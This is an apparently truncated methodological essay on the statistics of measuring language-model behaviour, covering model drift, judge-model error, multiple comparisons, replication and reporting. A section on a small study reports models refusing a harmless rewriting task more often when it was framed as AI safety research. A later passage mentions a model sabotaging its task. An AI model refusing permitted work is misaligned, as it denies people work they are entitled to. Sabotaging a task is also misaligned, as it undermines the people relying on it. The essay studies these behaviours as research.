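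Reasoning settings can matter as much as wording. When the prompt listed "yes" first, a reasoning budget of about 8,000 tokens raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 said yes from about 5% to about 39%. Bin Tareaf found that an instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points.

Temperature had little effect in Messing's tests. In a small check in Wu and Xiao's *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), one model gave identical results at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Their questions mostly produced acceptance rates near zero or 100%, so changing the temperature could have little effect. Miller's warning that a low temperature can shift the average still applies to rates between those extremes.

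### Models that change behind the same name

Wu and Xiao asked models whether they would give part of their money to a partner. One model, when told nothing about the partner, gave about 60% of the time. Within days, under the same model name, the rate was about 93%. Each cell held only 24 to 48 decisions, but chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The direction of the main effects was more stable. Telling the models that the partner had kept an earlier donation reduced giving each time, although one version of a model responded strongly to percentages and another did not.

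If the researchers in the example had tested the 69% group one week and the other groups the next, a change like this could have produced the whole gap. Kaplan describes a similar case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Providers also offer pinned versions, which are supposed to stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one pinned version of GPT-4o, used as an evaluator, gave different results in May and June 2026. A statistic for the coupling between the evaluator and the agents it scored averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. A fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight values of exactly zero,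 so the paper goes too far in calling an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of unannounced changes. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities normally fluctuate a little, so the researchers flagged a change only when the averages shifted far beyond their usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers they contacted replied. Both declined to give details, but one said it made changes regularly.

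Hosted models changed an average of 0.86 times a year. At that rate, if a researcher retests four models after a month, the chance that at least one has changed is about 25%. The rate ranged from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none detected at OpenAI. The method does not measure whether a change would affect an acceptance rate.

An unchanged model also sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, and researchers have to know how often this happens before they can recognise drift. When Huang sent identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart, 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers matched. For a GPT model, only 85.6% matched after a few days, which Huang attributes to noisier answers.

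### Hardware

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. That order can depend on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and how many requests the server handles at once. If the rounding changes one token early in a long chain of reasoning, everything after it can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied each of these conditions using a common 16-bit number format, and the outputs differed significantly even though the models always chose the most probable next token. Messing cites standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points from this effect, even at temperature zero.

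The probabilities also fluctuate. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this fluctuation over 50 runs per configuration on four GPU models. Recording the probability of "yes" therefore removes sampling randomness but leaves a small amount of hardware noise.

In most acceptance experiments, hardware adds mainly random error, which more trials reduce. Requests to a hosted model run on different machines and alongside different traffic, and Chauvin and colleagues note that ordinary sampling causes far more variation than hardware does. More trials do not remove the error if each model runs on its own fixed machine, or if the researcher runs one model's trials in a single large batch and the other model's trials individually.

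### When the judge misreads refusals

Suppose two models both accept 70% of offers, and a judge model reads their written replies. The judge recognises 95% of true acceptances from either model. It mistakes 10% of the first model's refusals for acceptances, but 25% of the second model's, perhaps because the second model declines more politely. The observed rates are

first model: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5%

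second model: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 74.0%.

The 4.5-point gap comes entirely from the judge. With 1,000 trials per cell, the gap would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), and more trials would only lower the p-value.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of true acceptances that it recognises, and its specificity q₀, the share of true refusals that it recognises. With p for the observed rate, the corrected rate is

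θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the first model this gives (0.695 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.595/0.85 = 70%, and for the second (0.74 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.49/0.70 = 70%.

In practice, researchers have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from responses that people have labelled, and the errors in those estimates widen the interval. With n judged trials, m₁ labelled acceptances and m₀ labelled refusals, the variance of the corrected rate is about

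[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

More judged trials shrink only the first term. The denominator is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so dividing by it enlarges all three terms. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary observations when they compute the final interval, much as the Agresti-Coull method does.

The table applies the formula to the two models without that last adjustment. The assumptions are that people label a random sample of each model's responses, that 70% of those responses are true acceptances, and that every estimate equals its expected value.

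| Judged trials per cell | Uncorrected gap, in points | Corrected, 200 labels per model | Corrected, 1,000 labels per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 ± 12.5 | 0 ± 17.7 | 0 ± 16.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 ± 3.9 | 0 ± 8.8 | 0 ± 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 ± 1.2 | 0 ± 7.3 | 0 ± 3.6 |

With 200 labels per model, the corrected margin stays above 7 points even with unlimited trials. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 1,100 labels per model. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels according to which kind of mistake widens the interval more.

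The models could also be compared using the human labels alone. With 200 labelled responses per model, the margin would be 9.0 points, barely wider than the 8.8 points from 1,000 judged trials plus the correction. With 1,000 labels per model, it would be 4.0 points, narrower than the 6.0 points from the corrected judge results. The judge becomes useful only when judged trials far outnumber labels. A newer method, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it with the judge's results, giving them less weight when the judge is poor.

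Labelling only one model's responses and reusing the estimated error rates for the other takes less work but is risky. In the example, correcting both models with the first model's error rates would divide the false gap by 0.85, enlarging it from 4.5 to 5.3 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points ahead according to the known answers, but 4.6 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge. A shared correction widened this false deficit to 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's measured accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models, so a check for that difference would have given no clear warning.

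In biology, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but the same judge put it 12.7 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model missed the true difference by 1.2 points in mathematics. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones there, and no correction fully makes up for that.

Several studies have measured how much the choice of judge affects scores. In Messing's analysis of a safety test with three judges, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, to differences in how generously judges score. Generating more responses doesn't change those differences. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*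 (2026), the judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the prompting strategy did, but it explained almost none of the variation in translation scores.

Rerunning the same judge reveals little about this error. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), one judge's agreement with the reference labels changed by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures. Replacing its detailed scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points, though the effect differed for another combination of judge and model.

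Most of these judges had to rate quality, which is harder than recognising a yes or a no. Huang let models state their moral decisions in free text and had two judges from different companies classify 22,741 of the responses. The judges agreed on 99.3%, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had made a decision at all. On 120 deliberately difficult responses, a human reader agreed with one judge 88% of the time and with the other 78%, and almost all of these disagreements were also about whether there was a decision. In an acceptance experiment, judge error will probably be concentrated in hedged replies, so a model that hedges more will have more of its replies misclassified.

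### Measuring these errors

Generalizability theory, a branch of test theory, treats wordings, runs and raters as samples from larger sets of equally suitable ones. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial, applies the theory to language models that rate language learners' writing. It warns that a paraphrase must keep the task the same. In an offer experiment, a paraphrase can change the sentence structure but not the sum or the deadline.

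Treating wording as a random factor means calculating the gap separately for each wording and basing the standard error on how much those gaps vary. With V wordings and n trials per model for each, the variance of the average gap is

σ²/V + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(Vn),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true gap across wordings. Only more wordings reduce the first term.

Suppose two models each answer five paraphrases of a prompt, 200 times per paraphrase, and the gaps in acceptance rate are 7, 1, 12, −4 and 9 points, which average 5. Pooling all 1,000 trials per model would give a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points and a p-value of 0.01. But the five gaps have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 6.4/√5, or 2.9. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −3 to +13. Sampling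 alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Subtracting that variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 4.6 points due to wording (σ), though five wordings give only a rough estimate.

Repeat runs on different days work the same way if each day includes every model and every wording. Huang collected one form of the questions at a time, so could not separate changes over time from differences between forms within a model. Huang recommends spreading the forms over the whole period and rerunning some identical prompts before combining data from different dates. Where a provider reveals token probabilities, the one-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues can run alongside the experiment. They estimate that checking one model hourly costs $0.14 a year.

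A second judge should score the same responses, so that the researcher can compare the gap under each judge. If the gap changes, people should first label the responses on which the judges disagree. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than human labels, because two judges can make the same mistake. Estimating sensitivity and specificity also requires human labels for a random sample of responses, because the disputed responses alone would make both judges look worse than they are.

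These checks multiply the number of responses, but they don't all have to be large. Messing projected the cost of the safety test from a baseline of 141 items, one prompt and one judge. Three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the baseline cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost.

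## Candidate signals, selection and replication

Extra wordings, judges and runs cost money, so researchers save them for gaps that look interesting, which they usually find by looking at the results. In the example, the 69% group stands out because it is the lowest of the four, but one group would come last even if all the models were identical. A gap noticed this way is a candidate signal, an observed difference that is worth testing again but is not yet enough evidence for a claim.

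### How far apart identical models end up

If four identical models were each tested on 100 trials, their highest and lowest acceptance rates would differ by about 9 points on average, more than the 7 points in the example. This expected gap grows with the number of groups. The table assumes a true acceptance rate of 72.5%, the average of the four cells, which gives each observed rate a standard error of 4.5 points.

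| Identical groups, 100 trials each | Average gap between lowest and highest, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 12.7 |
| 16 | 15.8 |

If four models were identical, the lowest measured acceptance rate would average about 68%, so 69% is slightly higher than expected for the lowest of four. The objection rates for Greenblatt's sixteen wordings, however, spanned 34 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 100 trials each.

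A chi-square test examines all four cells at once. It takes each cell's distance from the overall average, squares it, divides by the variance of a single cell and adds up the results:

[(−3.5)² + (−1.5)² + 1.5² + 3.5²] / 19.9 = 29/19.9 = 1.45.

Four identical models would average 3 on this measure and would reach 1.45 or more about 69% of the time (p ≈ 0.7). The four rates are closer together than those of identical models usually are.

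A joint test can miss one unusual group among many ordinary ones because the ordinary groups dilute its effect, so the 69% group is worth checking directly. It is 3.5 points below the overall average. If the four models were identical, the lowest would still be at least that far below the average in about two out of three experiments.

### Correcting for several comparisons

Four groups allow six pairwise tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equal. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The actual chance is lower because the six tests reuse the same four scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated 2,000 experiments in which four equal models answered the same 400 questions, and 19% of them produced at least one false alarm.

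The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowered the false-alarm rate in that simulation to 4%. Holm's method, which Šuppa and Kopčan used for their two hypotheses, gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. With three tests, it compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The adjusted p-values are the same three multiplied by 3, 2 and 1, with any that falls below the one before it raised to match.

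| Comparison | p-value | Holm's threshold | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% v 76% | 0.27 | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| 69% v 74% | 0.43 | 0.025 | 0.87 |
| 69% v 71% | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The method stops at the first row because the result there is not significant. The highest group would have needed to reach 84% for significance, or 82% in a single uncorrected test.

Correcting for three comparisons is enough only if the researcher had planned beforehand to compare every other group with the 69% group, perhaps because it was the model already in use. If that group stood out only after the results were in, the correction has to cover all six pairs, and the smallest adjusted p-value becomes 1. The software library *evalci* avoids this problem by correcting across every pair of models, including pairs a user might prefer to leave out.

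Multiple comparisons also require wider intervals. For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which for six comparisons replaces each 95% interval with one of about 99.1%. The interval for the 7-point gap, originally −5 to +19 points, then widens to about −10 to +24 points.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters most when gaps are small. *Statistical Methods* also compared six older models on 1,497 shared exam questions, where the best and worst were 5.3 points apart. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three was not significant under a second, equally defensible method, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

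Large effects mostly survive correction for multiple comparisons. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) relabelled the source of a model's earlier mistake and measured how often the model then corrected the mistake. The main table has 48 comparisons over twelve combinations of model and task. Ten combinations had a significant effect before Holm's correction and nine afterwards. The combination that dropped out had only one significant effect, of 23 points, while one of the best-supported effects was 53 points.

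### Choices made after seeing the data

A multiple-testing correction can account only for tests that the researcher knows about and reports. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the "garden of forking paths" argument that a p-value can be invalid even if the researcher ran only one test, because they would have chosen a different test if the data had been different.

In the example, a researcher sees that one model has the lowest acceptance rate and tests it against the other three combined. The researcher runs only one test, but would have tested whichever model came out lowest. If all four models have the same true acceptance rate, the result will therefore be significant about 10% of the time, not 5%. If the researcher would also have tested a model that stood out at the top, the figure is about 17%.

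Further choices raise the chance of a false alarm. A researcher can count garbled replies as refusals or drop them, include or exclude an awkward wording, and pool the other groups or compare them separately. These three choices allow eight analyses, each easy to defend. If the eight were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would occur 34% of the time. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many more such choices, including the model version, the temperature and the handling of retries, and notes that the number of possible analyses multiplies with them.

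It can also be hard to tell afterwards which choices mattered. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 project by Breznau and colleagues in which independent teams submitted their own analyses. The choices the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in the teams' results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

### False discoveries and partial pooling

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods limit the chance of even one false positive. That is strict for a researcher screening many ideas, who may accept some false positives if most of the findings are real. Such a researcher can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. To keep this rate at 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and declares it and all smaller ones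 significant. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses this method for exploratory analysis because 60 uncorrected tests would produce about three false positives even if no effect existed.

In the example the thresholds would be 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, and none of the three p-values passes. The methods differ more when some effects are real. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, compared them using data from a programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites. The programme had a significant effect at seven sites without correction, six when controlling the false discovery rate, and five with Bonferroni.

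Gelman and colleagues object to all these corrections. They doubt that two groups ever have exactly the same true value, so they worry less about false alarms than about getting a difference's direction or size wrong. Standard corrections widen the interval but don't change the estimate, so a gap exaggerated by selection stays exaggerated. They propose partial pooling instead, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, with larger moves for groups with noisier data.

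*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) gives the weight that an observed rate should keep:

w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₙ²).

σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and σₙ is the standard error of one cell. The pooled estimate is w times the observed rate plus (1 − w) times the average. If σ₀ is 3 points and each cell has 100 trials, then w = 9/(9 + 19.9), or 0.31. Pooling then moves the 69% to 71.4% and the 76% to 73.6%, which shrinks the gap from 7 points to 2.2. It also lowers the typical error of each estimate from 4.5 points to 2.5, provided the assumed σ₀ is right. With 1,000 trials per cell, w would be 0.82 and the gap would shrink only to 5.7 points.

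That proviso matters with so few groups. In the example, the observed rates have a variance of 9.7 squared points, less than the 19.9 expected from sampling alone. The simplest estimate of σ₀ is therefore zero, which would pull all four groups to exactly 72.5%, but four groups are too few to justify that much confidence. If σ₀ were 5 points, the estimated gap would be 3.9 points.

Partial pooling also assumes that the groups are comparable. If three of them are versions of one model and the fourth comes from another developer, pulling the fourth's estimate towards the others could hide a real difference. Gelman and colleagues allow for this by adding known features of the groups to the statistical model, so that each estimate moves towards the value expected for groups of its kind.

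### How often a significant result is true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas about how models behave, and 100 of them are true. With 20% power, 20 of the true ideas produce a significant result. Of the 900 false ideas, 45 (5%) produce one by chance. Of the 65 significant results, 20, or 31%, come from true ideas.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, put this as a formula. With R for the ratio of true to false ideas among those tested, and α for the significance threshold, the share of significant results that are true is

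power × R/(power × R + α).

| True ideas among those tested | 20% power | 50% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 53% | 64% |
| 1 in 4 | 57% | 77% | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 91% | 94% |

With 100 observations per cell, the power to detect a true gap of 7 points is 20%, which is realistic for small studies. *Power-up*, a reanalysis of power in neuroscience, cites an earlier, much-debated estimate of 21% power for the median study in that field.

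Nobody knows what proportion of ideas about model behaviour are true. A specific prediction from earlier work should be considered more likely to be true than a hunch formed while looking through results. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) provides some evidence against optimism. It tested prompting techniques that supposedly improve reasoning, and often found no consistent improvement.

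Flexible analysis lowers the share further. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the proportion of results that would not have been significant but are reported as findings anyway. If that proportion is 10%, the 31% drops to 18%. Repeated testing by different people has a similar effect. If five teams each test the same idea with 20% power and at least one finds a significant result, the idea has about a 25% chance of being true. Experiments on language models cost little to run, so many people can try an idea, and the one who gets a striking result has the most reason to post it.

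In a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that many claims are false but called Ioannidis's proof partly circular. They argued that his model weakens the evidence so much that no study could provide more than modest support for an effect. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same title, that his formulas work with any significance threshold and that the probability of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his own examples.

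The 31% is an average over all results below 0.05. With the same 1-in-10 odds and 20% power, the figure is about 62% for results below 0.001 but 22% for results between 0.04 and 0.05. A reader who knows a result's p-value should therefore not apply the average to that result.

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses another criticism, that Ioannidis's model treats ideas as either true or false, although real effects vary in size. The criticism applies to acceptance rates because two different language models will rarely have exactly equal rates. In this case, "false" is best understood as meaning that the gap is too small to matter.

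The gap in the example is not significant, so even the 31% would be too high. The data are at most 1.85 times as probable under a true gap of 7 points as under no gap. A starting probability of 10% for the 7-point gap would therefore rise to at most 17%, and to less after accounting for the selection of the lowest and highest groups.

### A published claim and its reanalysis

In a dispute over mathematical reasoning, the conclusion depended heavily on which score differences counted as chance. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 new versions of each problem and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions. The paper reports that for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was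 more than one standard deviation from the centre of the new scores. They concluded that the models were not capable of formal reasoning.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reanalysed the published scores. Each model's original score was based on only 100 questions and so had a wide uncertainty interval. For the models highlighted in the post, the scores on the 50 new sets fell within that interval. Only four of the 25 models scored significantly differently on the new questions under Fisher's exact test, three worse and one better.

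They also tested whether the models declined as a group. Since related models are not independent, they picked one from each of seven families or lines. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest models and 0.078 with the smallest, which they called weak evidence.

Even a real decline would not have shown a lack of reasoning, because the new problems often contained larger numbers. In the paper's printed template, the total number of toys ranged from 100 to 500, while the original problem had 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this change alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting the arithmetic right on that problem by 4.5 points, compared with a 5.9-point fall in its overall score.

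The paper's result on irrelevant remarks held up completely. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added one to each problem, every model did significantly worse, and GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63%.

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they had compared the 50 new scores with the original score using a one-sample t-test, and that the difference was significant for nearly all the models they examined. They accepted that the decline would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and left readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions. They think a model that truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so a random success rate is the wrong starting point. They acknowledged that they should have stated their assumptions more clearly.

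The t-test treats the original score as exact and divides the standard deviation of the new sets' scores by √50. For Phi-3.5-mini, the original score was 88.0% and the new sets averaged 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the difference is about 12 standard errors. If the original problems are instead treated as one more set of versions, their score is 1.7 standard deviations above the average, with a p-value of about 0.09. Generating more sets would increase the number of standard errors without limit but barely change the number of standard deviations. The second calculation fits the claim better, because Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to show that the original problems were special.

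The reanalysis also has weaknesses. It did not use a paired comparison, which would have been more precise because the old and new problems share templates. It also did not correct for 25 tests, and two of its four significant results appear to come from errors in the original table. The table gives the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b the same average and standard deviation on the new problems, although their original scores were 50% and 33%. The same is true of Llama3-8b, the only model that appeared to improve. The p-values for the other two models are roughly 0.01 and 0.02, above the 0.002 threshold at which Holm's method would start.

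In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for the shared templates. Eight changed significantly before any correction, whereas chance would produce one on average. Gemma-7b, which had the largest decline in the original table, was not among the eight.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers, and after they adjusted for this, four of the eight cases were no longer statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the arithmetic was too easy to matter. One Gemma model got 98.9% of the calculations right in its answers to GSM8K problems, compared with 98.3% for the new versions. Over four calculations per problem, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8, so arithmetic explains only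 part of this model's decline.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the decline was no longer statistically significant for five of the eight models under all four alternative prompts. They describe the effect as vanishing, but a non-significant result from 100 templates is weak evidence that it did.

### A small study of refusals

*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a blog post, describes an experiment much closer to the example. Four models were asked to rewrite harmful questions as safe ones for a set of harmless prompts. Adding "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave partial answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

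The experiment used 100 items and three runs, and the post reports the average number of refusals without an interval or significance test. Three runs of the same items are not 300 independent trials. If ρ, the correlation between responses to one item, is 0.3, they carry as much information as about 190 independent trials. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples of that size, they would need to differ by about 6 points around a refusal rate of 10%, or 9 points around 30%, for the difference to be significant. Both conditions used the same items, so a paired analysis could detect smaller effects, and the author could run one on the existing data.

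The result appeared in two of four models, and the author called it odd, which suggests that nobody had predicted it. The experiment can't support the post's broader suggestion that alignment makes public models less useful for safety research, because any added phrase that draws attention to the harmful source material might have the same effect. A follow-up could compare the phrase with others of similar length, such as "for a school newsletter", on new items.

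In Scale Labs' data on requests from people defending computer systems, refusals were most common when a request combined attack-related words with a statement of authorisation. This makes the refusal result more plausible but does not replicate it, since the task and wording were different. People who mention authorisation may also be making riskier requests.

The refusal study is a good candidate signal. It concerns something that affects researchers' daily work, and repeating it would take an afternoon.

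### Replicating the example

A second experiment is more informative than any correction of the first. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication raises the chance that a finding is true. If a significant result has a 31% chance of being real, a new study with 80% power raises that chance to about 93% if it finds a significant effect in the same direction, and lowers it to about 9% if it finds nothing significant. However, of 166 links between genes and common diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

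In the example, the researcher would first write down one hypothesis, that the group that scored 69% accepts less often than the group that scored 76%. The researcher would also decide in advance how to score replies, how to treat unclear ones, which test to use and how many trials to run. The new analysis would exclude the old data, because they are the reason for choosing these two groups.

A study sized for the full 7 points would probably be too small. Partial pooling gave estimates of 2.2 and 3.9 points under two different assumptions, so half of the observed gap is a reasonable target. Detecting 69% against 72.5% with 80% power takes

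7.85 × (0.2139 + 0.1994)/0.035² ≈ 2,650 trials per cell,

or 5,300 for the two groups. If the true gap were 2.2 points, each cell would need about 6,800.

These have to be independent trials, or the equivalent. The researcher does not need to write 2,650 new items, because both groups can answer the same ones. About 530 items sampled five times each would give the same precision if the two groups' per-item acceptance rates had a correlation of 0.8. A lower correlation would require more items.

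The items should be new, since the old ones may happen to favour one group, and should come in several wordings. 2,650 trials per cell are enough for a claim about the average of ten listed wordings, but a claim about offers in general needs more. If the gap varied across wordings by 4.6 points, as in the five-wording example of the previous section, detecting an average gap of 3.5 points would take more than 13 wordings even with unlimited trials. With 25 wordings, it would take about 5,800 trials per cell.

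Public preregistration is normally a good safeguard, but it is weaker for language models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that preregistration works because the data do not exist yet. With a released model, anyone can run the experiment first and then register the plan that worked. The paper proposes preregistering for a model that is not yet available. This suits a claim about a whole family of models but cannot test a claim about one existing version. In that case, a second person could write new items after the researcher has registered the plan.

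The plan should also state what each outcome would mean. Suppose the researcher judges that a gap below 3.5 points would not change any decision. With 2,650 trials per cell, the margin of error for the gap is about 2.4 points.

| Observed gap, in points | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +3.6 to +8.4 | Confirmed, at about the original size |
| 3.5 | +1.1 to +5.9 | Confirmed but smaller than 7 points |
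| 1.8 | −0.6 to +4.2 | Undecided |
| 0 | −2.4 to +2.4 | Ended, since the interval excludes 3.5 |
| −4 | −6.4 to −1.6 | Ended, with a new candidate signal in the other direction |

An observed gap above about 2.5 points confirms the direction of the difference, and if the gap is below about 1 point, the researcher drops the candidate signal. The chance of dropping it is 80% if there is no true gap, and the chance of confirming it is 80% if the true gap is 3.5 points. If the result falls between the two thresholds, the researcher should collect more data only under a rule set in advance, because testing repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result is significant raises the chance of a false positive.

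### Whether safety work can wait

Some people who work on AI safety would object that waiting for strong evidence is too slow. Strict corrections do cause researchers to miss real effects. If a model is less willing to accept honest offers because it distrusts its developer, missing that may be far worse than losing a week to a false alarm.

This is a good argument for following up weak signals. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 ideas are true, and the ideas are tested with 20% power. Researchers could follow up only the results with p < 0.05, or all those with p < 0.20. In either case, the second study has 80% power and must find a significant effect in the same direction.

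| First threshold | Follow-up studies | Real effects confirmed | False effects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.20 | about 220 | 35 | 4 or 5 |

The looser threshold more than doubles the number of real effects found, and about nine in ten of the confirmed effects are still real. It requires three to four times as many follow-up studies, which can be worthwhile for language models. If a signal has a 10% chance of being real and the follow-up has an 80% chance of confirming a real effect, the follow-up is worth running whenever a true finding is worth more than 12.5 times the follow-up's cost. At one cent per response, 5,300 responses cost $53. The example's p-value of 0.27 is above even the looser threshold, but at that price a researcher with a good reason to suspect this group could still justify the experiment.

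The objection is a much weaker defence of announcing the result before replicating it. Other people may change a prompt, avoid a model or build further experiments on a public claim, and most of them will not know how small the cells were. Precautions can also do harm. A developer who rewrites an offer to reassure a model that was never suspicious may make the offer worse for other models. A replication that takes a day does not delay a safety decision by much. A developer who has to act sooner can choose a precaution that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as having people read a sample of the refusals, without claiming that the groups differ.

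Showing that the 69% group accepts less often than the others requires enough trials to measure each group's acceptance rate. Some safety findings don't require comparing rates. For example, one verified case of a model sabotaging its task shows that it can do so, however rarely.

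## How to report an exploratory comparison

A researcher who has noticed the 69% group but hasn't yet run the replication can still publish the observation, since other people may have data that bear on it or a reason to test it sooner. The report is useful to them if they can recalculate the result and see how the researcher picked out this group. Presenting the gap as the outcome of a planned test, when it was noticed only after the results were in, will mislead them.

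### What to include and why

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Counts as well as percentages | With 69 of 100 and 76 of 100, readers can calculate any interval or test themselves |
| The number of distinct items and of samples per item | A hundred trials on ten items may carry only as much information as 27 independent ones |
| The interval for the gap, its method and its confidence level | Separate intervals for the two rates don't give it, and shared items need a different formula |
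| Every comparison, including abandoned ones | The largest of many gaps is usually wide by chance |
| Exclusions, counted for each model | Dropping six garbled replies can turn 69% into 73% |
| Exact prompts, settings, model versions and dates | A new wording or an unannounced update can move a rate by more than 7 points |
| The scoring method and how well it agrees with people | A judge model may misread one model's refusals more often than another's |
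| Which analyses the researcher planned, and when | A p-value means less if the data suggested the test |

Researchers most easily forget to report the comparisons they abandoned. Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows why these matter with a simulation of anchoring, the pull that a number mentioned earlier exerts on a later estimate. Vaccaro tried 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, system prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other choices. Some versions showed strong anchoring of the kind found in humans, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present the agreement as a robustness check. Vaccaro's template for study plans therefore includes the number of prompts and the models tried during development, along with the exact wording of the prompts.

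A model's public name is rarely enough to identify what the researcher tested. The checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) separates three levels of identification: a name alone, a pinned version or dedicated deployment, and a self-hosted model with a record of its files, software and hardware. It also includes reporting the model names returned with the responses throughout the run, since these can reveal that the model changed even though the requested name stayed the same.

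Labelling a result exploratory should also change which statistics are reported. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends that researchers report open-ended exploration descriptively, with confidence intervals and no claims of significance. For a limited set of exploratory analyses, it accepts significance tests that control the false discovery rate. The researcher in the example should report the result descriptively unless they can list every analysis they would have considered.

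### Published standards

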